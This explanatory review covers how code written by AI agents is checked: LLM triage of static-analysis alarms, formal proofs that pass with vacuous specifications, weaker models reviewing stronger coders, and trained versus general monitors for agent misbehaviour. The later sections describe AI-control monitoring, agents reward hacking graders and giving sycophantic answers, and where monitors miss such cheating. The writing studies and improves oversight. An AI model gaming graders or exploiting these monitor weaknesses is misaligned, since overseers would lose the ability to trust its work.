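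The choice of model and framework also affects how many false alarms are removed and how many real flaws are missed. In a test on 50 alerts from real Java projects, GPT-5 in the OpenHands framework recognised 93% of the false alarms, but the published percentages imply that it also dismissed about two thirds of the real flaws. DeepSeek Chat in the same framework recognised only 39% of the false alarms and dismissed no real flaws. The exact figures mean little with samples this small, but they show why the rate of removed false alarms should be judged together with the rate of missed flaws.

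Being able to explore the code seems to matter more than being given a lot of it. On 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent recognised 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed 1 of 28 real findings. The same model recognised only 8 of the false alarms when it had to answer at once. Giving it all the files that the agent had opened made no difference to that number. (Many of these alerts concerned matters such as unused variables, so the test says less about serious flaws.)

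In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alarms from the Chinese technology company Tencent's own analyser, which is in daily use. Of these alarms, 76% were false. Models asked directly about each alarm were right only 40% to 55% of the time. The best method first uses static analysis to work out which conditions must hold for the program to reach the suspected fault, then has the model judge whether they can all hold at once. It removed 94% to 98% of the false alarms and kept 75% to 88% of the real bugs, depending on the model.

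Tencent's reviewers spend 10 to 20 minutes on each alarm, so reviewing the whole set would take them 72 to 144 hours. At the highest price in the study, $0.12 an alarm, processing the set with a model would cost about $52. But even the most careful model would have discarded about 13 of the 105 real bugs.

Du and colleagues also tried four older trained classifiers. One rejected every alarm, and another kept 87% of the real bugs but removed only 19% of the false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifiers because the team didn't retrain them on Tencent's code, but it does show what a company without labelled examples would get.

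Iranmanesh and colleagues found that success on a benchmark doesn't predict success on real projects. Their filter gives the model the path the data takes and advice about the type of flaw. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, its F1 was 0.91 on the OWASP Benchmark but 0.37 on alerts from seven open-source projects. With GPT-5, it reached 0.96 on the same alerts. Operators therefore have to test a filter on their own code before trusting it.

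This kind of filter can't recover a flaw that the analyser missed. Suppose 1% of an agent's changes contain a flaw, and CodeQL performs as it did on GPT-4o's code, with 34% recall and an 11% false-positive rate. Only about 3% of its alarms would be real. A filter that removes 94% of the false alarms and keeps 88% of the real ones would raise precision to roughly 31%, which would greatly help reviewers. But recall would fall from 34% to 30%, so about 70% of the flaws would go undetected.

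Improving the rules avoids the expense of asking a model about every alert. Sajadi and colleagues wrote additions to CodeQL's rules that removed 82% of the false reports they studied, but only 16% of all reports, because many additions fitted just one project. Coding agents could adapt the additions to a new project in between half and two thirds of cases. When the agents had to start from scratch, they succeeded in 28% of cases. People can inspect a changed rule, and it produces the same result each time it runs on the same code.

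### Specification, program, proof and checker

Formal verification involves a specification, a program, a proof and a checker. The specification states the conditions under which the program must work and what must be true of its result. The checker is software that accepts the proof only if every step follows.

In Dafny, a programming language made for verification, a function's specification consists of "requires" and "ensures" clauses. A requires clause, or precondition, limits the inputs, for example to non-negative numbers. An ensures clause, or postcondition, describes the output.

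Sorting a list of numbers makes a good example. A first attempt at the postcondition might demand that the output be in order:

for all positions i < j in the output: output[i] ≤ output[j]

A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list contains no pair of numbers that could be out of order. The proof takes one line, and the checker correctly accepts it. The program is then "verified", even though it returns an empty list when given 3, 1, 2.

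The specification lacks a second condition, that the output contain the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times:

for every number v: count(v, output) = count(v, input)

Returning an empty list now fails for every input except an empty one, and the program has to sort. One simple method takes each number in turn and inserts it into its place among those already sorted. To prove that this method works, the programmer states an invariant, which is a fact that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that after k steps the first k numbers are in order and the whole list still contains the original numbers.

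The invariant holds at the start, when k is 0 and there are no numbers to be out of order. If it holds after k steps, inserting the next number correctly makes it hold after k + 1. Once the loop has processed all n numbers, the invariant implies that the whole list is in order and complete, as the specification requires. The proof also has to show that the loop ends. This argument covers lists of every length, while testing can only try some lists.

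Checking an invariant is mechanical, though finding the right one takes skill. In Lean, a language used for both mathematics and programs, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) traces this design to proof assistants of the 1970s and 1980s. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how, so a user has to trust the kernel but not the much larger and less predictable system that found the proof.

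Dafny and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs) require less detail. The programmer supplies hints such as invariants, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof. This saves work, but users must trust a larger piece of software. If they translate the program into another language to run it, they must also trust the translation.

### How much can models prove?

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) define vericoding as having a language model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They published 12,504 specifications in September 2025 and tested nine models on those that passed quality checks. The models received error messages after each failure and usually had five attempts per task.

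| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus (Rust) | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

The well-known figures are in the middle column, which counts a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. They exclude 4,006 Lean tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 42%. Many tasks are the same problems translated into different languages, so the languages account for much of the gap. Dafny's solver does much of the proving, while Verus also requires proofs that values stay within the limits of the computer's number formats. Bursuc and colleagues think the models did worse in Lean because they had learnt it mainly from mathematics.

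Results have improved quickly since then, largely because models now get more attempts and better tools. Yao let GPT-5.4 search Lean's mathematical library and make up to 50 calls per task, and it solved 95% of 423 Lean specifications selected from the benchmark. Because of this selection, the result isn't directly comparable with the earlier 27%.

*AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much repeated attempts help a model produce verified code. The system lets a model revise its program up to 20 times, using the checker's error messages and notes on earlier failures. On 250 competition problems translated into Dafny, it verified 56% of solutions, compared with 12% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Its success rate was 75% on easy problems and 28% on hard ones.

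The same system reached 93% on DafnyBench, an older test on which the best published result in 2024 was 68%. The test provides the program and specification, and a model only has to restore missing hints. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) points out that the test measures local repairs, not whether a model can correct a specification or build proofs across a whole project.

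*Vero* (2026) tests whether models can write both code and Lean proofs for whole projects of several connected modules. It uses 43 projects adapted from real ones. In August 2026 the best setup completed 27 of them, and no setup completed 10 of the others. The projects leave out most programs that run several processes at once, because these are hard to translate into Lean. Still, within a year models have progressed from single functions, mostly with solutions under 100 lines, to complete small projects. The difficulty of finding proofs is therefore a weak reason to dismiss formal verification as a way to check a code specialist.

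### Proofs of too little

The empty-list problem occurs in practice. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that a model had translated poorly from another language. The proofs in these cases were valid, but they did not prove what the task's writer had intended.

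In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model solves a task in Dafny and the solution is then translated into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 as the model and gave it 164 simple programming tasks, with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of those accepted had no postcondition, which is the statement of what must be true when the program finishes. Dafny had proved that these programs always finish and break none of the language's basic rules, but it had proved nothing about whether they give the right answer.

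Most did give the right answer, since about 93% of all the solutions passed the benchmark's basic tests. Those tests provided the evidence of correctness, and the label "verified" added very little. The model was not necessarily at fault, because the example in its instructions had no postcondition either.

By a stricter measure in the same experiment, only 1.9% of the accepted solutions had a postcondition that referred to a property defined in the separate specification. Some of the others had a postcondition written directly into the program, which can also be meaningful. Vempaty and colleagues therefore warn against treating a missing reference as proof that a specification is empty.

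Their own system requires such a reference in every part of a program. This excludes solutions with no postcondition, but not those with a bad one. For example, if a function should return the largest number in a list, a program that always returns zero would satisfy a postcondition that only requires a result of zero or more.

On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs failed tests that the system had not been given. Weak specifications are the most likely cause, but errors in translating the program or in the tests could also explain some failures. Of 1,316 verified programs that had passed their tests, only 41% also passed stricter checks, which included running the postcondition on known right and wrong answers. For most of the others, the code worked but the specification probably did not fully describe the task.

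Better specifications appear to help. Breen and colleagues supplied the specifications themselves, after a language model had compared all 250 with the original problems and flagged 14 for correction. The verified programs for the easy and medium problems gave no wrong answers on the original tests.

However, only 32 of the 75 verified solutions to easy problems and 6 of the 52 to medium ones passed the tests. The rest ran out of time or memory. The specifications didn't cover speed, so the model could use a slow method that was easy to prove correct. Translating Dafny into Python slowed the programs further. Competition tests have tight limits, and many ordinary programs would run well enough, but a reviewer can't assume that verified code is usable.

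### Can a weak checker rely on a strong coder's proof?

The case for doing so comes mainly from people associated with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who co-authored the vericoding benchmark and supervised Yao's thesis. Yao argues that because AI makes it faster to find and exploit flaws, the best defence is to prove that exploits are impossible. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications and models do the rest. They also note that having weaker language models check AI-written code gives no formal guarantee.

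Formal proof is an appealing way to oversee an AI that specialises in code. A language model that reviews code has to understand it, which gets harder as the code gets cleverer. A proof checker only has to confirm that each step of a proof follows logically, and it can do this for a program that neither it nor its operator could have written. The AI's skill is also an advantage, since a better programmer is likely to be better at finding proofs. The operator can refuse any code that comes without a proof.

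The argument works especially well for one task in the vericoding benchmark, which is to add two whole numbers written as long strings of zeros and ones. The few-line specification requires the output to consist of zeros and ones and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. Someone who couldn't write the program could still see that this specification is right. The program and proof are much harder to produce. In this task's group of large-number problems, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus.

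Most requests to a coding agent don't come with a formal specification. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes an "intent gap" between what people ask for in ordinary language and what a program precisely does. Closing it means turning the request into conditions that a machine can check, and only the user can say whether those conditions are right. A proof can't settle this, because it takes the specification as given.

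Another gap is the side effects of an agent's work, since the specifications in these benchmarks mostly relate a function's inputs to its outputs. People have written specifications for wider behaviour, including that of an entire operating-system kernel, seL4. But such a specification describes the finished system, so it doesn't cover the many commands an agent runs during a session that never become part of that system.

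A more practical difficulty is that hardly any existing software comes with a specification. Breen and colleagues counted roughly 400 million Python files on the code-sharing site GitHub, but only 120,000 Dafny files. An agent working on an old project would need specifications for the parts it changes and whatever they rely on. Yao lists seL4, verified encryption libraries and a verified compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) as systems already in use, but adds that each took a great deal of expert work. Operators are most likely to insist on proof for small, stable components like these, where a mistake can do serious damage.

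Models could write the specifications too, which would save human effort, but a weaker checker would again have to judge the specialist's work, in this case whether its specification matches the request. This may still be easier than judging the program. The full specification for sorting has two conditions, and noticing that one is missing takes less programming skill than finding a mistake in a fast sorting program. It still takes some skill in logic, and an omission is easy to overlook.

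Simple tools can catch some bad specifications. Vempaty and colleagues' check for a postcondition linked to the specification takes under ten milliseconds for each part of a program. Testing whether a postcondition rejects a few wrong answers would expose the empty list at once. Lahiri suggests that less critical work may not need a full specification, only a few tests chosen to expose likely misunderstandings. In each case, someone who knows what the user wanted has to supply the right and wrong answers.

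## Can a general model review code it could not have written?

Few requests to a coding agent come with a formal specification, so a monitor usually has to read the code and judge it. If a specialist coding model wrote the code, the monitor is often a general model that could not have written it. Such a monitor can still be useful if checking a program is easier than writing one.

### One fault is enough to reject

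An author has to get every part of a program right, but a reviewer needs to find only one fault to reject it. Someone who could never have devised a fast sorting method can still notice that a number is missing from its output. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) makes a similar argument about effort. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search and many tokens, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a few specific guesses about the fault and some way to check them.

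This argument works well for rejecting code but less well for approving it. To approve a program, a reviewer has to be confident that it contains no serious faults, which can mean understanding nearly all of it. If most of an agent's changes are fine, most of the monitor's decisions should be approvals.

The reviewer's advantage also shrinks as the author improves. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing any given fault, independently of the others. If a change contains five faults, the reviewer will notice at least one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If a better author leaves only one fault, that probability falls to 30%. The true figure is probably lower, because a fault that a good author overlooks is unlikely to be easy to spot.

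Models can also fail to recognise a correct answer that they are able to produce. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports that when a model answers the same question many times, the models that score the attempts don't always pick out a correct answer when there is one. The paper finds this gap in coding as well as in maths and science. A model's best work is therefore a poor guide to what it can recognise. The gap doesn't refute the argument that checking an answer is easier than producing one, since producing one correct answer in many attempts is easier than getting it right the first time.

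### A reviewer built from a frontier model

Trębacz and colleagues trained a code reviewer as part of two OpenAI coding models, GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. By October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside OpenAI, as well as every pull request inside the company.

The team wanted the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the cost, which they express as:

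P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10 through distraction and lost trust. A comment that is right with probability p then saves 60p − 5 − 10(1 − p) minutes on average, which is positive if p is above about 21%. If catching the bug saves 600 minutes, the threshold falls to about 2.5%. A comment that saves two minutes by catching a typo isn't worth making even if it is certainly right.

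By this formula, a monitor that guards against disasters should raise an alarm on fairly weak evidence. For everyday use, OpenAI's team accepted modestly lower recall to get higher precision, because people bypass a tool that is slow or noisy. Developers can change the balance with written instructions. The team accepts over-sensitivity in the automated checks used to train code-writing models, because no developer has to deal with those false alarms.

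Most earlier automated review gave the model only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and perhaps some surrounding code. In one study, people graded reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could also explore the whole repository, or project folder, and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated training improved the results further and made comments less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

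The team also varied how many tokens the reviewer could use. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs in the test, and using more tokens mostly reduced false alarms. This supports the claim that checking code can take less compute than writing it. However, recall was lower on code written by Codex than on human code, and it fell faster as the token limit was reduced. The test was also fairly easy for the reviewer, because it included only bugs that an earlier OpenAI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. It does not measure how many bugs both reviewers would miss.

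In actual use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of these comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on human pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both. The seven-point difference is modest, but it is better evidence of precision than of recall, since these rates don't count the problems the reviewer missed. The two kinds of pull request may also differ in difficulty and in who handles them.

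OpenAI's reviewer shows that a specialised monitor need not be small. Unlike the detectors that researchers fine-tuned on old security fixes, it is a strong general model with extra training for one job. But it shares an underlying model with the system that wrote the code, so the two may miss the same errors, and it doesn't show what happens when the code's author is far more capable than the reviewer.

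### Bugs that the diff doesn't show

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on bugs that people had found and fixed. They traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and had agents review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. Three language models then judged whether any of an agent's top five comments described the bug. The public part of the benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects.

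Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, while Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, caught 47.7%. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had spotted before merging and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The 64.2% is more impressive because those bugs had already got through whatever review the project did. Each kind of bug makes up half of the tasks, so human review alone necessarily scores 50%. Human reviewers and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1%.

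The benchmark measures recall on known bugs. Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and the results don't show how many of the comments that didn't match a known bug were correct. The test also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, and a code specialist's worst mistakes might be of that kind.

The odds that an agent caught a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or a test run. Agents also did worse on larger changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file. On 800 tasks from two private projects at a large company, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects, and that difference explains about a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be due to memory, since the models could have seen the public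 projects in training but not the private ones.

Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of reviews and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Opus 5 commented on the file in 91.9% of reviews and identified the bug in 75%. In most failures, therefore, the agent had opened the right file but did not understand the code. A reviewer with less programming skill than the code's author should be especially prone to this.

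Running the code can partly make up for this, because a crash or a wrong result reveals a fault even to a reviewer that hasn't understood the program. But agents ran code in only about 8% of their turns. Opus 5 ran it somewhat more often than OpenAI's models and found a few bugs that the others missed. In one case, it installed the project's build tools and proved that a file was missing from the finished product. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) cites earlier work in which checkers that run code and checkers that only read it had different strengths and worked best together.

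A smaller model can be a reasonable reviewer. In Yang and colleagues' test of ten models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caught 78% as many bugs as Opus 5 at 21% of the cost, but Claude Haiku 4.5 caught only 33% of the bugs, the fewest of any model. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 reviewed code better than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 150 samples. The results don't strictly conflict, because Yang and colleagues didn't test Sonnet 4.6, but they are a reason to try a reviewer on one's own code before choosing it by size.

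### One reviewer or a team of specialists?

If one reviewer overlooks things, it seems natural to use several, each looking for a different kind of problem. These reviewers are usually copies of one general model given different instructions, not models trained as specialists.

Rajan (2025), in *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory*, makes a theoretical case for combining checkers. If the checkers err independently, each new one adds information about whether the code has a bug, though less than the one before. Rajan built four automatic checkers, for correctness, security, performance and style. On 29 hand-picked programs, accuracy rose from an average of 32.8% for a single checker to 72.4% for all four.

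The average for single checkers is low because three of the four scored about 21% or less. The correctness checker alone scored 75.9%, better than the whole team. On the full set of 99 programs, the team caught 76.1% of the faulty ones but also flagged half of the correct ones, for an accuracy of 68.7%. Since 71 of the programs had bugs, flagging every program would have been 71.7% accurate.

Rajan got the highest accuracy on the 29 programs, 79.3%, with just two checkers, correctness and performance. Adding the other two lowered accuracy to 72.4%. All four checkers follow fixed rules, so we can infer little from these results about teams of language models.

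Teams of language models haven't shown a clear advantage either. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared an existing system of 18 specialist agents with a single agent that received all of their instructions in one prompt. Both used GPT-4o-mini to review 328 changes to Java code. Language-model judges rated 55.8% of the single agent's reviews fully accurate, against 48.6% of the team's, and the team used 29 times as many tokens. In a second comparison, where the agents could use tools, the team did better on this measure, by 74.9% to 63.6%. But 20% of its comments didn't ask for any improvement to the code, compared with 2% of the single agent's, and it used almost ten times as many tokens. GPT-4o-mini is an old, weak model, the kind one might expect to benefit most from dividing up the work.

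Yang and colleagues got a similar result with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Letting it delegate parts of a review to sub-agents raised the share of bugs caught by about one percentage point, at more than three times the cost. Pooling five separate reviews gained 4.7 points for about five and a half times the cost. Simply instructing a single agent to report more of its findings gained 5.3 points and cost slightly less than the standard prompt. (The same instruction didn't help Opus 5, which already reported more.)

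A likely reason for these results is that copies of one model tend to notice and miss the same things, so their errors are far from independent. Adding reviewers also adds false alarms. If four reviewers each wrongly flag 10% of harmless changes and their errors are independent, together they will flag about 34% of them. The team then needs a good way to discard bad comments, which again requires judging code correctly.

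### What happens as the author pulls ahead?

The most direct evidence on this comes from Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, which keeps the reviewers fixed and varies the author. Li collected patches by 35 coding agents for the same 250 real software issues. The agents ran on different models in the same simple framework and solved between 20.0% and 77.6% of the issues, as measured by each project's tests. Three language models then judged every patch. They saw the description of the issue and the patch, but they could not explore the project or run anything. The table gives the median rates across the 35 agents:

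| Judge | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% |

A judge with these error rates adds little when the agent writing the code is already good. If the agent solves 75% of issues, about 80% of the patches that Gemini 3.5 Flash approves would be correct, compared with about 85% of those that GPT-6 Sol approves. Slightly more than half of the patches that GPT-6 Sol rejects would also be correct.

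Even these figures are too generous for the best agents, because the judges accepted more wrong patches from stronger agents. When Li compared agents on the same issues, the rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how often judges accepted its wrong patches averaged 0.82, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. Judges accepted wrong patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but this increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling stronger agents' correct patches from wrong ones. In a follow-up on the same issues with eight versions of another agent, the correlation was 0.94.

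The judge doesn't have to be the weaker programmer for this to happen. The correlation was highest for GPT-6 Sol, which is newer than the authoring models that Li names, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. A strong agent's failures probably look more like solutions, whoever reads them. Difficulty seems to matter too, since judges accepted wrong patches most often on issues that few other agents had solved. (In Li's data on web-browsing agents, this second pattern ran the other way.)

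However, the project tests sometimes fail a correct patch. If this happens more often to strong agents, the judges' apparent false acceptances would rise with the agents' skill even if the judges' judgement stayed the same.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) also found that checkers reject fewer wrong answers as the model producing them gets stronger. The gap between a strong checker, GPT-4o, and a weak one, Qwen2.5-7B, narrowed too, because neither added much. Replacing a weak reviewer with a better one may therefore help less than expected when the model writing the code is very strong.

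Other experiments let the reviewer rewrite the answer. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 competition problems and then review their own and each other's programs. The reviewer couldn't run the code, and it returned either the original program or a corrected one. The table shows how many of the final programs passed hidden tests:

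| Author | No review | GPT-5.5 reviews | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own work by almost 13 points, which is some evidence that a model can find faults it couldn't avoid, though a second attempt with more computation might have helped anyway. When it reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired 3 of the 10 that were wrong and broke 13 of the 106 that were right. The stronger model's review improved the weaker model's programs a great deal, but they were still no better than the stronger model's own.

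Zhang and Shrestha (2026), in *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model*, ran the same kind of test on 48 pairs of open models, with questions in maths, general knowledge, reasoning and code. Review by the weaker model made the stronger model's answers significantly worse in 22 pairs. These included 10 of the 13 pairs where the models' accuracy differed by at least 14 points, and 12 of the 35 closer pairs. In the worst case they single out, a 3-billion-parameter model lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on code by 12 points.

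Where only the author had been able to find the right answer, weaker reviewers left it intact 87% of the time in the pairs with a wide gap between author and reviewer, and 84% in the others. Losses are larger in the wide-gap pairs because there are more such answers to spoil, not because reviewers judge worse. A monitor that only flags code can't spoil an answer, but its mistakes would still appear as false alarms.

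Zhang and Shrestha also found, more worryingly for oversight, that a weaker model usually accepted a stronger one's mistakes even on questions it could answer correctly by itself. On those questions, its final answer was right only 17% of the time after it had read the stronger model's wrong answer. Reviewers kept over 90% of such right answers when shown their own work, so rereading wasn't the cause. Asking the reviewer to commit to its own answer first didn't solve the problem when the other model's answer was already in the prompt. Letting both models answer separately and having a small classifier choose between the answers gave results 2.7 points better on average than review by the weaker model. These models had at most 72 billion parameters and mostly ran without extended reasoning, so newer ones may be less easily swayed.

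None of these studies isolates a gap in code skill. Li's more successful agents ran on models that are probably better at most things. Xiang and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of who reviews whom from that of the difference in pass rates. For code tasks, Zhang and Shrestha measure the gap by accuracy on code, but the paired models can also differ in size, developer and general ability. A cleaner experiment would have the same reviewer check code from two models of about equal overall ability, only one of them a code specialist. Zhang and Shrestha's models include the kind of pair this would need, Qwen2.5-7B and its code-trained version, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. If differences in general ability cause most of the decline, a general monitor that matched the specialist overall would miss fewer faults than these results suggest.

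## Do trained monitors or general models better detect misbehaviour by AI agents?

An agent can misbehave while writing code that any reviewer would approve, for example by copying the answer from a file it had no permission to open. Unlike a code reviewer, a monitor for such problems has to determine from the task and the model's work on it whether the model cheated, sabotaged the task or broke a rule.

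Some experiments on this question come from research on AI control, in which a weaker, trusted model screens the work of a stronger, untrusted one (Ferrao and Kumar, *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents*, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI run monitors on live coding sessions, but it is hard to know how much a monitor misses there, so the miss rates below come from test sets with known answers.

### Fewer misses, more false alarms

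*AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 general models as monitors on 3,010 samples of other models' work. The samples come in pairs, with one honest and one dishonest response to the same task, so a monitor can't score well just by flagging tasks that look risky.

The benchmark covers rule-breaking, sycophancy and cheating. Rule-breaking includes writing programs with security flaws and giving harmful answers to questions. Sycophancy here means giving a wrong answer because something in the prompt suggested it, and the team kept only cases in which the same model had answered correctly without the suggestion. For cheating, which the team calls specification gaming, they added a loophole or an incentive to the request and kept a response only if two reviewers agreed that the model had exploited it.

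Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between the two rates was −0.54). Changing the instructions had a similar effect. When the team required monitors to quote evidence for their verdicts, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-positive rate rose from 36% to 58%. The gap between its recall and its false-positive rate shrank from 49 points to 35, so it flagged more work but was no better at telling good work from bad. One smaller model, Qwen3-14B, improved on both its miss rate and its false-positive rate.

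Rule-breaking was the easiest kind of misbehaviour to catch. Monitors often missed sycophancy, probably because the evidence is spread across the model's reasoning. The test used mostly cheap models, many now old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest monitors available in late 2026 perform.

### What a monitor learns from insecure code

Yang and colleagues also trained their own monitor by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a general model with 4 billion parameters, on different parts of a collection of 153,581 labelled responses. The collection contains rule-breaking and sycophancy but no cheating, so the benchmark's cheating samples show how the monitor handles a kind of misbehaviour it was not fine-tuned to detect.

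Training on secure and insecure programs cut the model's miss rate on insecure code from 59% to 0%, with false alarms on only 3% of the secure programs. But it raised the miss rate on cheating in code tasks from 49% to 86%. After training on the whole collection, the model still missed 70% of the cheating.

This is the central evidence on narrow training, because only the training changed, not the model or the test. The model likely learnt a narrower meaning of "misbehaviour". After training on thousands of examples in which bad work meant a security flaw, it would classify a program that contained the expected answers but no security flaw as acceptable. Lack of familiarity with code can't explain the failure, since the training data consisted of code. An operator who tested this monitor only on further examples of insecure code would have thought it nearly perfect.

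(The 0% is also suspiciously good. Classifiers trained on real flaws and their repairs did little better than guessing. The insecure programs here came from a synthetic dataset, and they may share a style that makes them easy to recognise.)

The team repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and published its false alarms as well. These change the picture somewhat. The last column is again recall minus the false-positive rate:

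| Training data | Insecure code missed | Cheating in code missed | False alarms on honest code | Difference, cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 43% | 47% | 10 points |
| Secure and insecure code | 0.3% | 90% | 1% | 9 points |
| Harmful and harmless answers to questions | 36% | 44% | 19% | 37 points |
| Whole collection | 0.4% | 78% | 0.7% | 21 points |

The untrained model was already poor at spotting cheating in code, flagging 57% of the cheating but also 47% of the honest work. Training on insecure code made it flag almost nothing in these tasks but hardly changed its ability to tell cheating from honest work. Zibaeirad and Vieira had found the same pattern with security flaws, where training mostly changed how readily a model answered "vulnerable".

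Training on the whole collection even improved the 8B model by this measure. If one response in a hundred were cheating, about 1% of the untrained model's alarms would be correct, compared with about 24% for the model trained on everything. The trained model would raise far fewer false alarms, but it would miss nearly four in five cheating responses. Lowering the alarm threshold could catch more of them, but the monitors in this benchmark gave only yes-or-no verdicts, so the results don't show how much that would help.

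The best training data for spotting cheating in code contained no code. Each row of the table describes a single training run, so the ranking may change if the runs are repeated. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a monitor for a coding agent needs to learn mainly from code.

### A tiny encoder against a large judge

A much smaller model produced what looks like the opposite result. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers, to detect reward hacking. Reward hacking means cheating an automatic grader to get a high score. The encoder has 14 million parameters and took 15 hours to train on a laptop.

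The data came from *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which contains 3,632 trajectories in which agents cheated on command-line tasks and 2,352 in which agents solved them honestly. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In the cheating trajectories, the prompt told the agent to cheat. The dataset also includes a version without that prompt, in which a model has rewritten the agent's messages to remove open references to hacking. Belenky and colleagues discarded about a third of these rewritten trajectories because the messages still mentioned the instruction to cheat.

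The encoder places each trajectory at a point on a sphere. Three yes-or-no facts describe each trajectory during training: whether the agent earned the reward, whether it cheated, and whether the prompt had told it to cheat. Training adjusts the encoder so that the distance between two points reflects how many of these facts differ:

target distance = 2 × number of differing facts ÷ 3

For example, a successful cheat (yes, yes, yes) and an ordinary honest success (yes, no, no) differ in two of the three facts, so their target distance is 4/3 on a sphere where opposite points are 2 apart. A simple classifier then learns which directions on the sphere correspond to cheating.

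The encoder did about as well as GPT-5.4 acting as a judge, but only when it could read the agent's written reasoning:

| Monitor | Agent's reasoning | AUROC | Recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Visible | 0.947 | 83% |
| LLM judge | Visible | 0.951 | 71% |
| Encoder | Removed | 0.621 | 9% |
| Encoder trained without reasoning | Removed | 0.763 | 23% |
| LLM judge | Removed | 0.917 | 44% |

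The rows use somewhat different test sets. The encoder's test set is harder because it includes agents that were prompted to cheat but didn't. On the 442 trajectories that both monitors judged with the reasoning visible, the encoder scored slightly higher, at 0.965 compared with 0.951. The judge's result without the reasoning comes from the full dataset.

Belenky and colleagues estimate that the encoder costs about a ten-thousandth as much as the judge, with a range from a thousandth to a hundred-thousandth. They compare the cost of the electricity for running the encoder on a laptop with the price of a call to GPT-5.4, roughly one cent.

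No task appears in both the training and the test data, so the encoder didn't just memorise tasks. But the agents, the instructions to cheat and the methods of preparing the data were the same in both. The preparation is especially worrying because the dataset's description mentions rewriting only for the cheating trajectories. The encoder may therefore have learnt to recognise the rewriting model's style as well as the cheating. That would help explain why its performance fell so much when the reasoning was removed, though reasoning also contains real evidence of intent. The judge's performance fell far less, and it couldn't have learnt such a pattern because it wasn't trained on these trajectories.

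The version trained without reasoning is the fairer test of whether a small model can detect cheating from actions alone. It can to some extent, but this version caught fewer than one in four cheats at a 5% false-positive rate. The cheats it missed consisted mostly of ordinary commands for looking through files, which honest agents also use.

### How much should a monitor read?

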